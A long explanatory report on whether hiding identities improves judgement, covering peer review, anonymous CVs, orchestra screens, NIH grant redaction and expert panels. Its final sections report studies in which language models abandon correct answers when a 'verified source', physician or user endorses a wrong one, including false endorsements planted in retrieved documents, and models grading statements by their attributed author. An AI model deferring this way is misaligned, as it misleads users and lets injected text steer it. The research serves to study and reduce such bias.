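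The study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, works out who would have won the conference's 108 places for talks, first using ratings from reviewers who saw authors' names and then using ratings from those who didn't. Blinding would have raised the number of Asian first authors from 19 to 29. It would also have raised the number of women among first authors from 35 to 39, even though the statistical model had linked blinding to a wider gap in favour of men. These differences are uncertain, because the effects of blinding by race, gender and coauthors' seniority were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

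The evidence on gender is mixed. At *Functional Ecology*, papers by women did as well as papers by men or slightly better, whether or not reviewers saw the authors' names. At WSDM, having a woman among the authors lowered the odds of a favourable verdict by 22%, which could have been chance, but when Tomkins and colleagues combined this result with those of earlier experiments, the disadvantage was statistically significant. The case for blinding is considerably stronger as a remedy for prestige bias than for sexism.

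### Agreement between reviewers

Reviewers disagree a lot whether or not they know who the author is. At WSDM, the scores that two blinded reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. Pleskac and colleagues found that averages of at least three reviews were moderately reliable both with and without blinding, but their two sets of reviewers agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions.

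That 40% does not measure how much the names mattered. The conference could accept about a fifth of the submissions as talks, so two random lists of that length would share about 20% of their entries. Two panels working under identical rules also disagree. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which put some submissions through two parallel reviews. The results suggested that if the conference had repeated its review process, it would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the same papers. Much of the difference between Pleskac and colleagues' two lists could therefore be ordinary noise. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac calls the variability between reviewers by far the strongest effect in the study and suggests choosing among the best submissions by lottery.

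Hiding authors' names may make reviewers disagree more. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) examined the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. From 2017 to 2018, scores fell for the most-cited third of authors but did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance rates barely changed, probably because most of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted without a boost from their authors' reputations. But the spread of scores among each paper's three reviewers grew, and the increase was significant for authors with high or middling reputations. Between 2018 and 2019, when the rules on names stayed the same, neither the scores nor the spread changed significantly.

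Sun and colleagues suggest that a well-known name gives reviewers a cue they can all agree on, and that without it they have to rely on a text that is harder to judge. More disagreement need not then mean worse judgement. Suppose that a rating is the sum of the paper's true quality, with variance 1, and the reviewer's own error, with variance 1.6. Two reviewers' ratings of a paper then have a correlation of

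1 / 2.6 ≈ 0.38

as at WSDM, and each rating has a correlation with true quality of 1/√2.6, or about 0.62. Now let every reviewer add the same bonus for fame, which has a variance of 0.4 and nothing to do with quality. The correlation between reviewers rises to 1.4/3, or about 0.47, while the correlation with quality falls to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The reviewers agree more and are right less often. If fame did track quality, both correlations could rise, so a change in agreement can't by itself show whether the names were helping.

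ICLR later made another change that seems to have reduced prestige bias. In 2020 it replaced its ten-point rating scale with one that had four options, and the link between authors' reputations and acceptance weakened, possibly because a coarse scale gives reviewers less room to express a slight preference for an author they admire. The change did not require hiding anything, but as with the switch to blinding, other things may have differed between the two years.

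### Whether the ratings predicted quality

Few of these experiments followed the papers after review. One by Pleskac and colleagues did, and it found little sign that knowing the authors made reviewers better judges. For submissions that became talks, neither the blinded nor the unblinded ratings predicted how highly raters in the audience scored the talk, how many people came or how many questions they asked. This is a weak test, because most weak submissions never became talks, which left less room for the ratings to vary. Across all 530 submissions, the two sets of ratings predicted eventual journal publication about equally well. They also predicted poster quality about equally well in the subset of posters that judges rated.

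Publication is an imperfect measure of quality because journal reviewers may share the biases under study. If journals favour prestigious authors, ratings that also favour them should predict publication better, even if they judge the work less accurately. The reviewers who saw names did no better at predicting publication, despite this possible advantage. When the researchers put both ratings into one statistical model, the blinded ratings clearly predicted publication and the unblinded ratings did not. The reverse was true for the impact factor of the journal that published the work. The margins of error overlap too much for either result to be evidence for one system over the other.

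The same data suggest that names do carry some information. Reviewers who saw names gave higher ratings to submissions from prestigious institutions, by 0.27 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prestige. For blinded reviewers, the figure was 0.18. About two-thirds of the advantage therefore remained under blinding, presumably because the abstracts were better or read as if they came from such places. Seeing the names added roughly the other third, though the difference was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the authors' other characteristics. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier trial, at a paediatrics journal, as similarly finding that more productive authors received higher ratings under blinding, which one would expect if experienced authors write better papers.

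The text of a submission already gives reviewers part of the information that a name would provide, so the question is whether the rest is useful. Prestige and seniority predicted some later outcomes in Pleskac and colleagues' data. For example, submissions from authors at more prestigious institutions ended up in journals with higher impact factors, although editors and reviewers at those journals may also have been influenced by the institutions' prestige. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that including authors' identities did not improve reliability or validity enough to justify the risk of favouring particular groups. In terms of Good's theorem, their reviewers had extra information but got no measurable benefit from it.

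Sun and colleagues found some evidence that blinding improved decisions. If blinding helps reviewers recognise weak work, the papers they reject should be weaker and so attract fewer citations. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018, under blinding, attracted significantly fewer citations over two years than papers it rejected in 2017, even though citations in the field were growing. The difference was even clearer for papers that their authors had not posted online before the decision, since reviewers were less likely to know who wrote them. But authors may also be quicker to post the papers they are proudest of, in which case the others would have attracted fewer citations under any system.

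The researchers could not run the matching test on accepted papers because the two years were not comparable. In 2017, only 12.3% of papers first appeared online after the decision, compared with 54.9% in 2018. Acceptance by a prestigious conference itself attracts citations, and papers posted after the decision have that advantage from their first day online.

Citations over two years are also a poor measure of original work, which often takes longer to win recognition. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their result may therefore have a less welcome explanation. Reviewers may be more willing to accept a risky idea when its authors are well known, and blinding would remove that advantage. If so, the papers rejected in 2018 were cited less partly because more of them were novel.

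## What happened when hiring, auditions, grants and expert panels were blinded?

Peer reviewers who see names mostly use them to favour authors who are already well known. Recruiters are less predictable, because some hold a foreign name or an address in a poor area against an applicant and others make allowances for it. Anonymising applications prevents both.

### Anonymous job applications

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the decree needed to enforce it. Instead, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, tested anonymous CVs on volunteers between November 2009 and November 2010. In the trial, described in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011), an adviser picked out suitable candidates for a vacancy. A random draw then decided whether the firm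 received their CVs with or without the personal details at the top, such as name, address and date of birth. When the CVs were anonymous, the adviser also arranged the interviews, so the firm learned who the candidates were only on meeting them.

Behaghel and colleagues compared candidates from immigrant backgrounds or deprived neighbourhoods with everyone else. Their chances of getting an interview were:

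| Type of CV | Immigrant background or deprived area | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| With personal details | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Anonymous | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |

Anonymity made the gap between the two groups much wider, although it was meant to close it. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research network that helped run the trial, reports that the gap grew by 10.7 percentage points for interviews and 3.7 points for hires.

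Behaghel and colleagues suggest that the missing details had helped recruiters to interpret the rest of the CV. A recruiter who sees a year without work may excuse it if the address is in an area where jobs are scarce, but can't do so if the address is hidden. Hiding the address can therefore hurt candidates from deprived areas even when the recruiter is fair. Suppose half the candidates in each area are good. In prosperous areas, 10% of the good candidates and 40% of the weak ones have a gap in their CVs. In deprived areas, where even good workers struggle to find jobs, the figures are 40% and 50%. A recruiter who knows the address should give a candidate with a gap a 20% chance of being good in a prosperous area and a 44% chance in a deprived one. If the address is hidden and the two areas supply equal numbers of candidates, the best estimate is 36% for both. Anonymity then makes the recruiter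 less accurate and leads them to underrate candidates from deprived areas who have gaps.

The firms in the trial were also unusual. About 62% of those invited agreed to take part, and according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, these volunteers were about twice as likely to interview minority candidates when they could see who the candidates were. Anonymity removed that preference. The journal version of the study, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel et al., 2015), attributes the result to both this self-selection and the lost context. A compulsory scheme would also have covered less welcoming firms, where anonymity might have helped, but the government abandoned the policy in 2015 without trying one.

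The trial did reduce recruiters' tendency to favour candidates of their own sex. Male recruiters who saw personal details interviewed 1 in 5 of the men and 1 in 27 of the women, but when the CVs were anonymous, they interviewed 1 in 13 of the men and 1 in 6 of the women. The change carried through to hiring, even though the interview revealed the candidate's sex, but the hiring figures are very uncertain because few candidates in any group got the job. Anonymity also countered female recruiters' weaker preference for women. The two effects cancelled out, so women's overall chances did not improve.

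Anonymous CVs don't seem to have changed the quality of recruits. Firms that used them filled their vacancies about as often and as quickly as firms that didn't, and kept a similar share of new employees after the trial period. These are crude measures of a good hire, but most studies of anonymous hiring don't measure the quality of hires at all.

Australian public servants also favoured the groups that anonymity was meant to protect. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 of them, from 14 agencies, to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. One group saw the CVs without names. Two other groups saw them with names, and each CV had a man's name in one group and a woman's in the other, such as Gary Richards and Wendy Richards.

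A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to reach the shortlist than the same CV without a name, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. Participants were 22.2% more likely to shortlist an Indigenous woman when they knew her identity, which was the largest effect. Most of the other minority candidates also did better when identified, but none of those differences was statistically significant by itself. Hiscox and colleagues concluded that anonymous shortlisting would probably set back the service's efforts to promote diversity.

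The participants knew they were in a study, and nobody was going to be hired, so they may have been more generous than usual. Hiscox and colleagues tried to check for this by excluding the few who might have guessed the study's purpose, which did not change the results. The results also differed widely between agencies. In one, participants were 55.4% more likely to shortlist minority men when they could identify them, while in others they showed no significant preference for women or minorities. Blinding could therefore have different effects in different agencies of the same government.

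Anonymous applications helped women and people of non-Western origin get interviews in Gothenburg, Sweden. Two city districts used them for many of their vacancies between 2004 and 2006, while a third recruited as usual. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, followed 3,529 applicants for 109 positions. In the third district, applicants of non-Western origin were 9 percentage points less likely to get an interview than Swedish applicants with similar qualifications, and women were 6 points less likely than men. In the anonymous districts, neither origin nor sex made a significant difference. Åslund and Nordström Skans estimate that anonymity raised the chance of an interview by about 8 points for each disadvantaged group, a large increase given that only 19% of all applicants got one.

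Women's chances of a job offer rose by about 6.5 percentage points, but anonymity made no detectable difference for non-Western applicants. Any bias against these applicants could have returned at the interview, where managers met them, but the data included too few job offers (167) for Åslund and Nordström Skans to establish whether it did.

The city did not choose the districts at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The third district's personnel office had stayed out partly because it thought anonymity would hinder its efforts to diversify the staff. Yet its managers, who chose the interviewees, picked fewer non-Western applicants than the applicants' qualifications would predict, so an organisation's good intentions are evidently a poor guide to which groups its recruiters favour.

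### Orchestra screens

The best-known argument for blinding comes from American orchestras, many of which began in the 1970s and 1980s to hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury could not see the musicians. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) concluded that the screens had helped women advance and be hired. They gathered records from eight major orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995 and covering 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds.

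Goldin and Rouse compared the same musicians' results in auditions with and without a screen, which removes lasting differences in talent between musicians. Comparing women's overall success in the two kinds of audition could mislead, because a screen can change who auditions. Åslund and Nordström Skans point out that Goldin and Rouse found the women who applied for blind auditions were less skilled on average. If so, women as a group could do worse behind a screen even if it helped each of them.

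In the working paper that preceded the article, Goldin and Rouse reported that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning a final round severalfold. Using separate data on orchestras' staff, they estimated that blind auditions could explain 25% to 46% of the increase in women's share of orchestra places since 1970.

These figures are much less certain than their fame suggests. The article's abstract says that some estimates have large standard errors and that one persistent effect runs in the opposite direction. The writer Christina Hoff Sommers emphasized these problems in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019. Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) quotes her criticisms of the study's small samples, contradictory results and failed tests of statistical significance. The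 statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how Goldin and Rouse had calculated the 50% figure, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias* quotes him as saying that "the data are too noisy to form any strong conclusions."

Goldin replied that the number came from isolating cases that involved the same people. This method accounts for differences in talent, but it also makes the sample much smaller, because it can't use musicians who auditioned only behind a screen or only in full view to estimate how a screen changes one person's chances. Few musicians reach a final, and fewer reach one under both systems, so the "severalfold" estimate is especially fragile.

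The study is weak evidence for how much screens help, and even weaker evidence for how much blinding would help in other settings. But noisy data do not show that the screens failed, as The Jakarta Post also notes. Juries may well have been biased against women, and a screen is a sensible precaution that hides very little a jury needs to know.

### Redacted grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested blinding after a 2011 study found that Black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win its funding. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (2021), Nakamura, Mann and colleagues had staff remove names, institutions and other identifying details from 1,200 old applications. A third of the applications came from Black scientists, a third came from white scientists and matched the first group on original scores and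 on features such as field and career stage, and a third were chosen at random from white scientists' applications. For each application, three new reviewers read the original and three others read the redacted version.

NIH reviewers score applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The averages were:

| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black scientists | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White scientists, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
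| White scientists, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the racial gap in both comparisons, entirely because white scientists' scores got worse. The main test that Nakamura and colleagues registered in advance was whether redaction affected the Black and the matched white applications differently. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six even if redaction affected both groups equally. The same test with the random white sample was significant, but they had not registered it beforehand. It also used the same Black applications, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

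The gap between the matched groups is surprising because their original scores were almost identical. Nakamura and colleagues attribute it mainly to regression to the mean. White applicants had better scores on average, so matching them to Black applicants meant picking many white applications that had scored worse than was typical for white applicants. Some of those had probably been unlucky with their first reviewers and did better with new ones.

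Reviewers do not seem to have marked Black scientists down for their race itself. Redaction cut the share of reviewers who correctly guessed that a Black applicant was Black from 58% to 28%, yet these applicants' scores hardly changed. White applicants' scores got worse, even though reviewers identified them as white about as often with redaction as without it, so the change was probably not due to reviewers being less aware of their race.

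Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. A halo effect from the applicant's reputation or university may have inflated the original scores, or redaction may have damaged the applications. For example, a leading user of a technique might leave out the details of the method, trusting reviewers to recognise their name, and the redacted version would then look incomplete. Established scientists are disproportionately white, so either explanation would produce the pattern in the table.

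If reputations had inflated the scores, blinding would make review fairer. But if the redacted applications were missing context, applicants who knew the rules would supply it, and the effect would fade. A trial in which scientists wrote their applications for anonymous review from the start could help to show which explanation is right. It would also avoid redaction, which took between 4 and 12 hours per application, including checks. The NIH receives about 55,000 applications a year, according to *Blinding peer review* (Taffe, 2021), so redacting all of them would take at least 220,000 hours.

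Blinding also conflicts with the NIH's criteria, under which reviewers consider the investigators and their environment as well as the proposal. A good plan is worth less if the people proposing it can't carry it out. Journal reviewers need such information less because the work they review is already finished.

### When bias and expertise come together

Funders can also try to reduce favouritism by choosing reviewers with no ties to the applicant's field. But reviewers who work in a field may rate its projects highly either because they favour it or because they can recognise good work in it. Danielle Li tried to measure both effects at the NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017).

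NIH review committees have permanent members, who serve for several years, and temporary members, who join as needed. Li treats an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer has cited the applicant's work. Because applicants cited by many reviewers may simply be better scientists, Li compares applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For instance, two permanent members might have cited one applicant, and two temporary members another. According to the study's online appendix, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the quality of such applicants is statistically similar. Permanent members have more influence over the committee, so if the first applicant does better, the likely reason is being close to more influential reviewers.

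That comparison reveals the effect of closeness, but not whether it comes from bias or knowledge. To separate them, Li needed a measure of how good each project was, including those that the NIH turned down, and used the publications and citations that followed from the research. In simplified form, the analysis fits an equation like this:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* · *C* + *c* · *Q* + *d* · *C* · *Q*

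Here *C* is the number of permanent members close to the applicant, and *Q* is the project's quality compared with the average. If *b* is positive, closeness helps an applicant whose project is average, which indicates bias. If *d* is positive, the committee distinguishes more sharply between good and bad projects when its permanent members know the area, which indicates expertise.

Li found that reviewers were both more biased towards projects in their own area and better informed about them, and that on balance the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Replacing these reviewers with impartial ones might therefore lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds.

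A biased reviewer can make better choices than an impartial one. In an invented example, a funder can support 100 of 200 projects. Half of the projects are in a specialist's area, and half of the projects inside and outside that area are good. An impartial reviewer who knows neither area well picks 50 projects from each, 30 of them good, for a total of 60 good projects. The specialist picks 70 projects from the familiar area, 45 of them good, and 30 from the other area, 20 of them good, for a total of 65. But a good project has a 90% chance of funding inside the specialist's area and only a 40% chance outside it, compared with 60% in either area under the impartial reviewer.

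Whether the specialist does better than the impartial reviewer depends on how much the specialist knows. If only 38 of the 70 familiar projects were good, the specialist's total would be 58, and the impartial reviewer would do better. Li's estimate is specific to the NIH, where reviewers are scientists who know their fields, and even there the advantage was slight.

Counting funded projects also misses how applicants respond to bias. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, Li asks whether researchers who expect the NIH to be biased against their field or institution will put as much effort into research and applications. The same concern arises in Taylor and Yildirim's model of blind review.

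Li's result is only sometimes relevant to blinding, because choosing a different judge isn't the same as hiding the applicant's name. A specialist who reviews an anonymous proposal still understands the subject and loses only what they know about the applicant, such as whether earlier projects succeeded. Li's study does not measure how much of the specialists' advantage came from knowing the people rather than the science.

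### Expert panels without names

Committee members can also be swayed by each other's rank. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Each expert answers a question privately, often with a forecast or an estimate. A coordinator then circulates the answers, sometimes with the reasons behind them, but without saying who gave which. The experts revise their answers over one or more additional rounds, and the coordinator usually takes the average or median of the final ones.

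In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi panels beat the plain average of individuals' separate estimates in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of combining opinions.

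Delphi's good record doesn't show how much anonymity contributed. Delphi also makes everyone commit to an answer before hearing the others, and gives them a chance to reconsider. Either feature might improve on an ordinary meeting even if every answer had a name attached. To isolate the effect of anonymity, an experimenter would have to run the same rounds with and without names, which is easier to arrange with AI agents than with human experts.

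Hiding names does not stop panel members from influencing each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 research projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. Whether those other evaluators came from a similar or a distant field made no measurable difference. People were more willing to lower their scores after seeing criticism than to raise them after seeing praise. This would push a panel towards rejecting projects even if nobody knew who the critics were.

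### What separated successes from failures

Blinding helped disadvantaged applicants when judges had been discriminating against them, and hurt them when judges had been favouring them. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* says that anonymity can reduce discrimination only when discrimination is high. In Gothenburg's ordinary recruitment, non-Western applicants were 9 percentage points less likely to get an interview than similar Swedish applicants. Among the French volunteers, the gap before anonymity was only 2.4 points, even without adjusting for differences in qualifications, so blinding had little to correct. An employer can test whether its recruiters favour or discriminate against a group by sending them identical CVs under different names, as the Australian trial did.

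Blinding also worked better when the remaining material made sense by itself. An orchestra's jury can judge the playing through a screen. Gothenburg's applicants filled in a form that asked for their education and experience, and education counted for more in the anonymous districts. But the French CVs and the NIH applications lost details that helped readers interpret the rest. An AI model marking an essay could have the same difficulty. If it doesn't know that the writer is still learning English, it may mistake awkward phrasing for muddled thinking. Telling the model this without giving the writer's name would help, but it would also let back in any prejudice against English learners.

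Most of these trials measured who was chosen, not whether the judges chose better people, so "success" usually means that a disadvantaged group did better. The Australian trial had no correct shortlist to compare the judges' choices against, and the NIH experiment did not test whether scores for redacted applications better predicted good research. The French firms kept similar shares of their recruits with and without anonymity, which suggests that blinding can change many people's prospects without visibly changing the quality of the decisions.

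## How strongly do language models respond to who is said to be speaking?

The Australian hiring trial put different names on the same CV. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They ask a question and suggest an answer, usually a wrong one, changing only who is said to have suggested it. Many count only the questions the model gets right without a suggestion, so that they don't mistake ignorance for deference.

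In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. One question was which colour is on Hungary's flag besides red and white. Qwen3.5 correctly answered green, but switched to blue when a note before the question attributed that answer to "the verified source". The note did not name the source or give any reasons.

| Model | Right without a note | Right answers abandoned after the note | Effect of a user's claim, relative to the source's |
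|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 91% | 88% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 47% | 83% | 75% |
| OLMo-2 | 82% | 83% | about equal |
| GPT-OSS | 77% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemma-4 | 90% | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 75% | 45% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 45% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97% | 1% | neither had an effect |

Seven of the eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their right answers, while Gemini-3.1-Pro abandoned almost none. The researchers' software could not extract an answer from nearly a quarter of Gemini's responses, but that share was the same with and without the note, so Gemini probably didn't abandon many more right answers than the software counted.

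Some reversals are reasonable, because a model that is unsure of its answer should defer to a sufficiently reliable source. The prompt did not indicate how reliable the source was, and the test did not measure how confident the models should have been in their answers. OLMo-3.1 got fewer than half of the questions right without a note, so many of the right answers it abandoned were probably guesses. A reversal is harder to excuse when the model knows the answer, as with the colours of Hungary's flag.

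The models also responded to how authoritative the label sounded. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note attributed it tentatively to "one source", 21% when the note called it "strongly suggested", and 67% when the note cited a verified source. In all five open-weight models, the tentative wording had the least effect and the verified source had the most.

### Deference to sources and to users

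Kumar and Chopra also had the user endorse the wrong answer by saying "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [wrong answer]". The last column of the table compares the effects of this claim and the verified source. The source raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 35, but the user's claim made almost no difference to Grok's rate and slightly lowered GPT-5.4's. One possible reason is that developers train models to resist users' mistakes but also to rely on search results and other outside material. However, OLMo-2 responded about equally to the source and the user's claim, and Qwen3.5 nearly so.

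This comparison changes more than the speaker, because the source's note was firm and came before the question, while the user was only "pretty sure" and spoke after it. In a stricter version, the prompt identified the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user" and quoted the same sentence. The three models in this test still favoured the wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to the source, by 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo-3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS.

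To test whether the two kinds of deference work differently inside a model, Kumar and Chopra changed its activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average these numbers over many prompts that contain the verified-source note, then subtract the average for the same questions without it. The resulting direction describes how the note typically shifts the activations. They can find a "user" direction in the same way.

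Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. If *h* were (3, 4) and *v* were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The note remains in the prompt, but the later layers no longer receive the part of its effect that lies along *v*.

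The table shows how removing each direction changed the rate at which models favoured the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
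| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place in all three models. But removing OLMo-3.1's source direction also reduced its deference to users, by slightly more than removing its user direction did.

These results are surprising because the two directions are very similar. They are about 25 degrees apart in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 and only 6 degrees apart in GPT-OSS. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents that somebody has endorsed an answer and the small remainder represents who, but they have not isolated the two parts. In a second experiment, which supports this distinction, they shifted the activations for the label from the "source" pattern towards the "user" pattern without changing the text. This removed 55 to 61% of the gap between the two speakers, and the opposite shift made the models more deferential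 to users.

The method did not work on every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction associated with the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Gemma-4 often followed the verified source, but none of the directions tested reliably controlled whether it did.

A developer that stops a model from deferring to users may leave its deference to sources almost unchanged, and a test for sycophancy would not detect this. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 show the pattern in their answers, so the evidence doesn't depend on interpreting activations. The problem matters most for agents that read search results and company files. When Kumar and Chopra put the false endorsement inside a retrieved document, four open-weight models gave the wrong answer 41 to 70% of the time, which was less often than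 with an inserted note but often enough to mislead an agent that relies on such documents.

### How rank changes the effect

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether models also distinguish between ranks within a profession. They gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line in which a person of a given rank endorsed an answer. Unlike most researchers, they included endorsements of right answers as well as wrong ones.

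One of the clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It got 54.3% right without a suggestion. The suggestions changed its accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Speaker | Suggests the right answer | Suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
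| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's suggestion had by far the largest effect in both columns. A wrong suggestion from the physician also left the model more confident in its answers. But the model did worse when a first-year student suggested the right answer than when nobody suggested anything, which makes sense only if first-year students do worse than guessing.

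The pattern was less regular in other models. Wrong suggestions from students raised Qwen-2.5-14B's score on MedQA by 15 to 18 points, and only the physician's wrong suggestions lowered it. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Phi-4 got 27% without a suggestion, barely better than guessing, while a version of the same model trained to reason got 70%. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, without letting it write anything first, which may have understated some models' knowledge. Reasoning models did not resist the labels better than the others, but because they could not write out their reasoning, their results don't show whether reasoning would have helped.

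In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) took medical questions that three small models had answered correctly and suggested the same wrong answer, attributing it to speakers of different ranks. The suggestion had little effect when it came from a first-year student, but when it came from a physician, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

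The researchers then calculated which answer each model would have given if it had stopped after each layer. The physician's wrong answer overtook the right one for good at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, but not until layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen. Until that point, Gemma's activations favoured much the same answers as they did without a suggestion. They then changed abruptly, which did not usually happen when the suggestion came from a lower-ranking speaker.

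Joswin and colleagues describe this as erasing the right answer. They trained simple classifiers to identify the right answer from a model's activations on questions asked without a suggestion, then applied them to questions on which the physician's suggestion had changed the model's answer. In Gemma, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But the classifiers may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, since that was often the right answer in the runs used to train them. If so, the drop may show only that the model was preparing to give a different answer.

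One of the researchers' examples suggests that a model keeps some of the relevant knowledge even when it follows a wrong suggestion. When they asked Gemma to write out its reasoning about a patient with untreated diabetes, it correctly worked out that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but it still chose the physician's answer, which listed bicarbonate as high.

### Why claimed expertise sometimes makes no difference

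In another experiment, users' claims to expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user endorsed a wrong answer. When the user said only "I believe the right answer is" and named that answer, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. When users also described themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, no model's rate of agreement differed by more than 4.4% between the three levels.

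Grammatical person affected models' agreement more than the speaker's expertise did. Models agreed more often with a speaker who wrote in the first person ("I believe") than with one the prompt described in the third person ("they believe"). Wang and colleagues measured an average increase of 13.6%.

The models' small size and age can't fully explain why expertise made so little difference, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in both this study and Joswin's. It treated beginners and experts almost alike in one and distinguished sharply between students and physicians in the other. The explanation probably lies in the prompts, which differ in at least three ways:

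- Credentials: Joswin and colleagues used recognised medical ranks for medical questions. Wang and colleagues used looser descriptions, such as "a Capable in Econometrics" or an expert who leads "initiatives that drive innovation".
- Position: Joswin and colleagues put the suggestion after the question, while Wang and colleagues put it before, so that the model read the question with an answer already in view.
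- Speaker: Joswin's experts were third parties, while Wang's main test had users vouch for themselves.

Llama's average activations for intermediate and advanced users were nearly identical. This fits the first explanation, since the model may not have distinguished much between the descriptions. A fair test would use the same credentials in both positions and for both kinds of speaker.

Wang's finding on grammar doesn't necessarily conflict with Kumar and Chopra's finding that sources usually outweigh users. Wang and colleagues compared the same expert in the first and third person, while Kumar and Chopra compared a user with a source described as verified. A third party's opinion can carry less weight than a user's unless the prompt describes the source as verified. Kumar and Chopra also tested newer models, and training against sycophancy may have weakened the effect of "I believe" in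 the meantime. They didn't compare prompts that differed only in whether the user claimed expertise, so their results don't show how much the claim itself contributed.

These results suggest that the most obvious label to blind is not always the most influential. Deleting "I am a professor" from a user's message may have less effect than deleting "I believe", while a phrase such as "board-certified physician" or "verified source" in a document may have a large effect. All of these phrases are unverified claims in the text.

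### Models as evaluators

Companies and researchers also use models to grade texts, and naming an author can change the grade. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. The models then rated their agreement with each statement, first with no author given and then with nine attributions, such as "a person from China" or the name of another AI model.

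When no author was given, the models gave one another's statements average agreement scores above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, its agreement was 24 percentage points lower than in the blind ratings. Agreement on that topic fell by 14 points for Grok 2, 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop could have been due to chance.

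DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle and so should not hold such a view. The second score therefore reflected whether the view suited the speaker rather than whether the statement was convincing.

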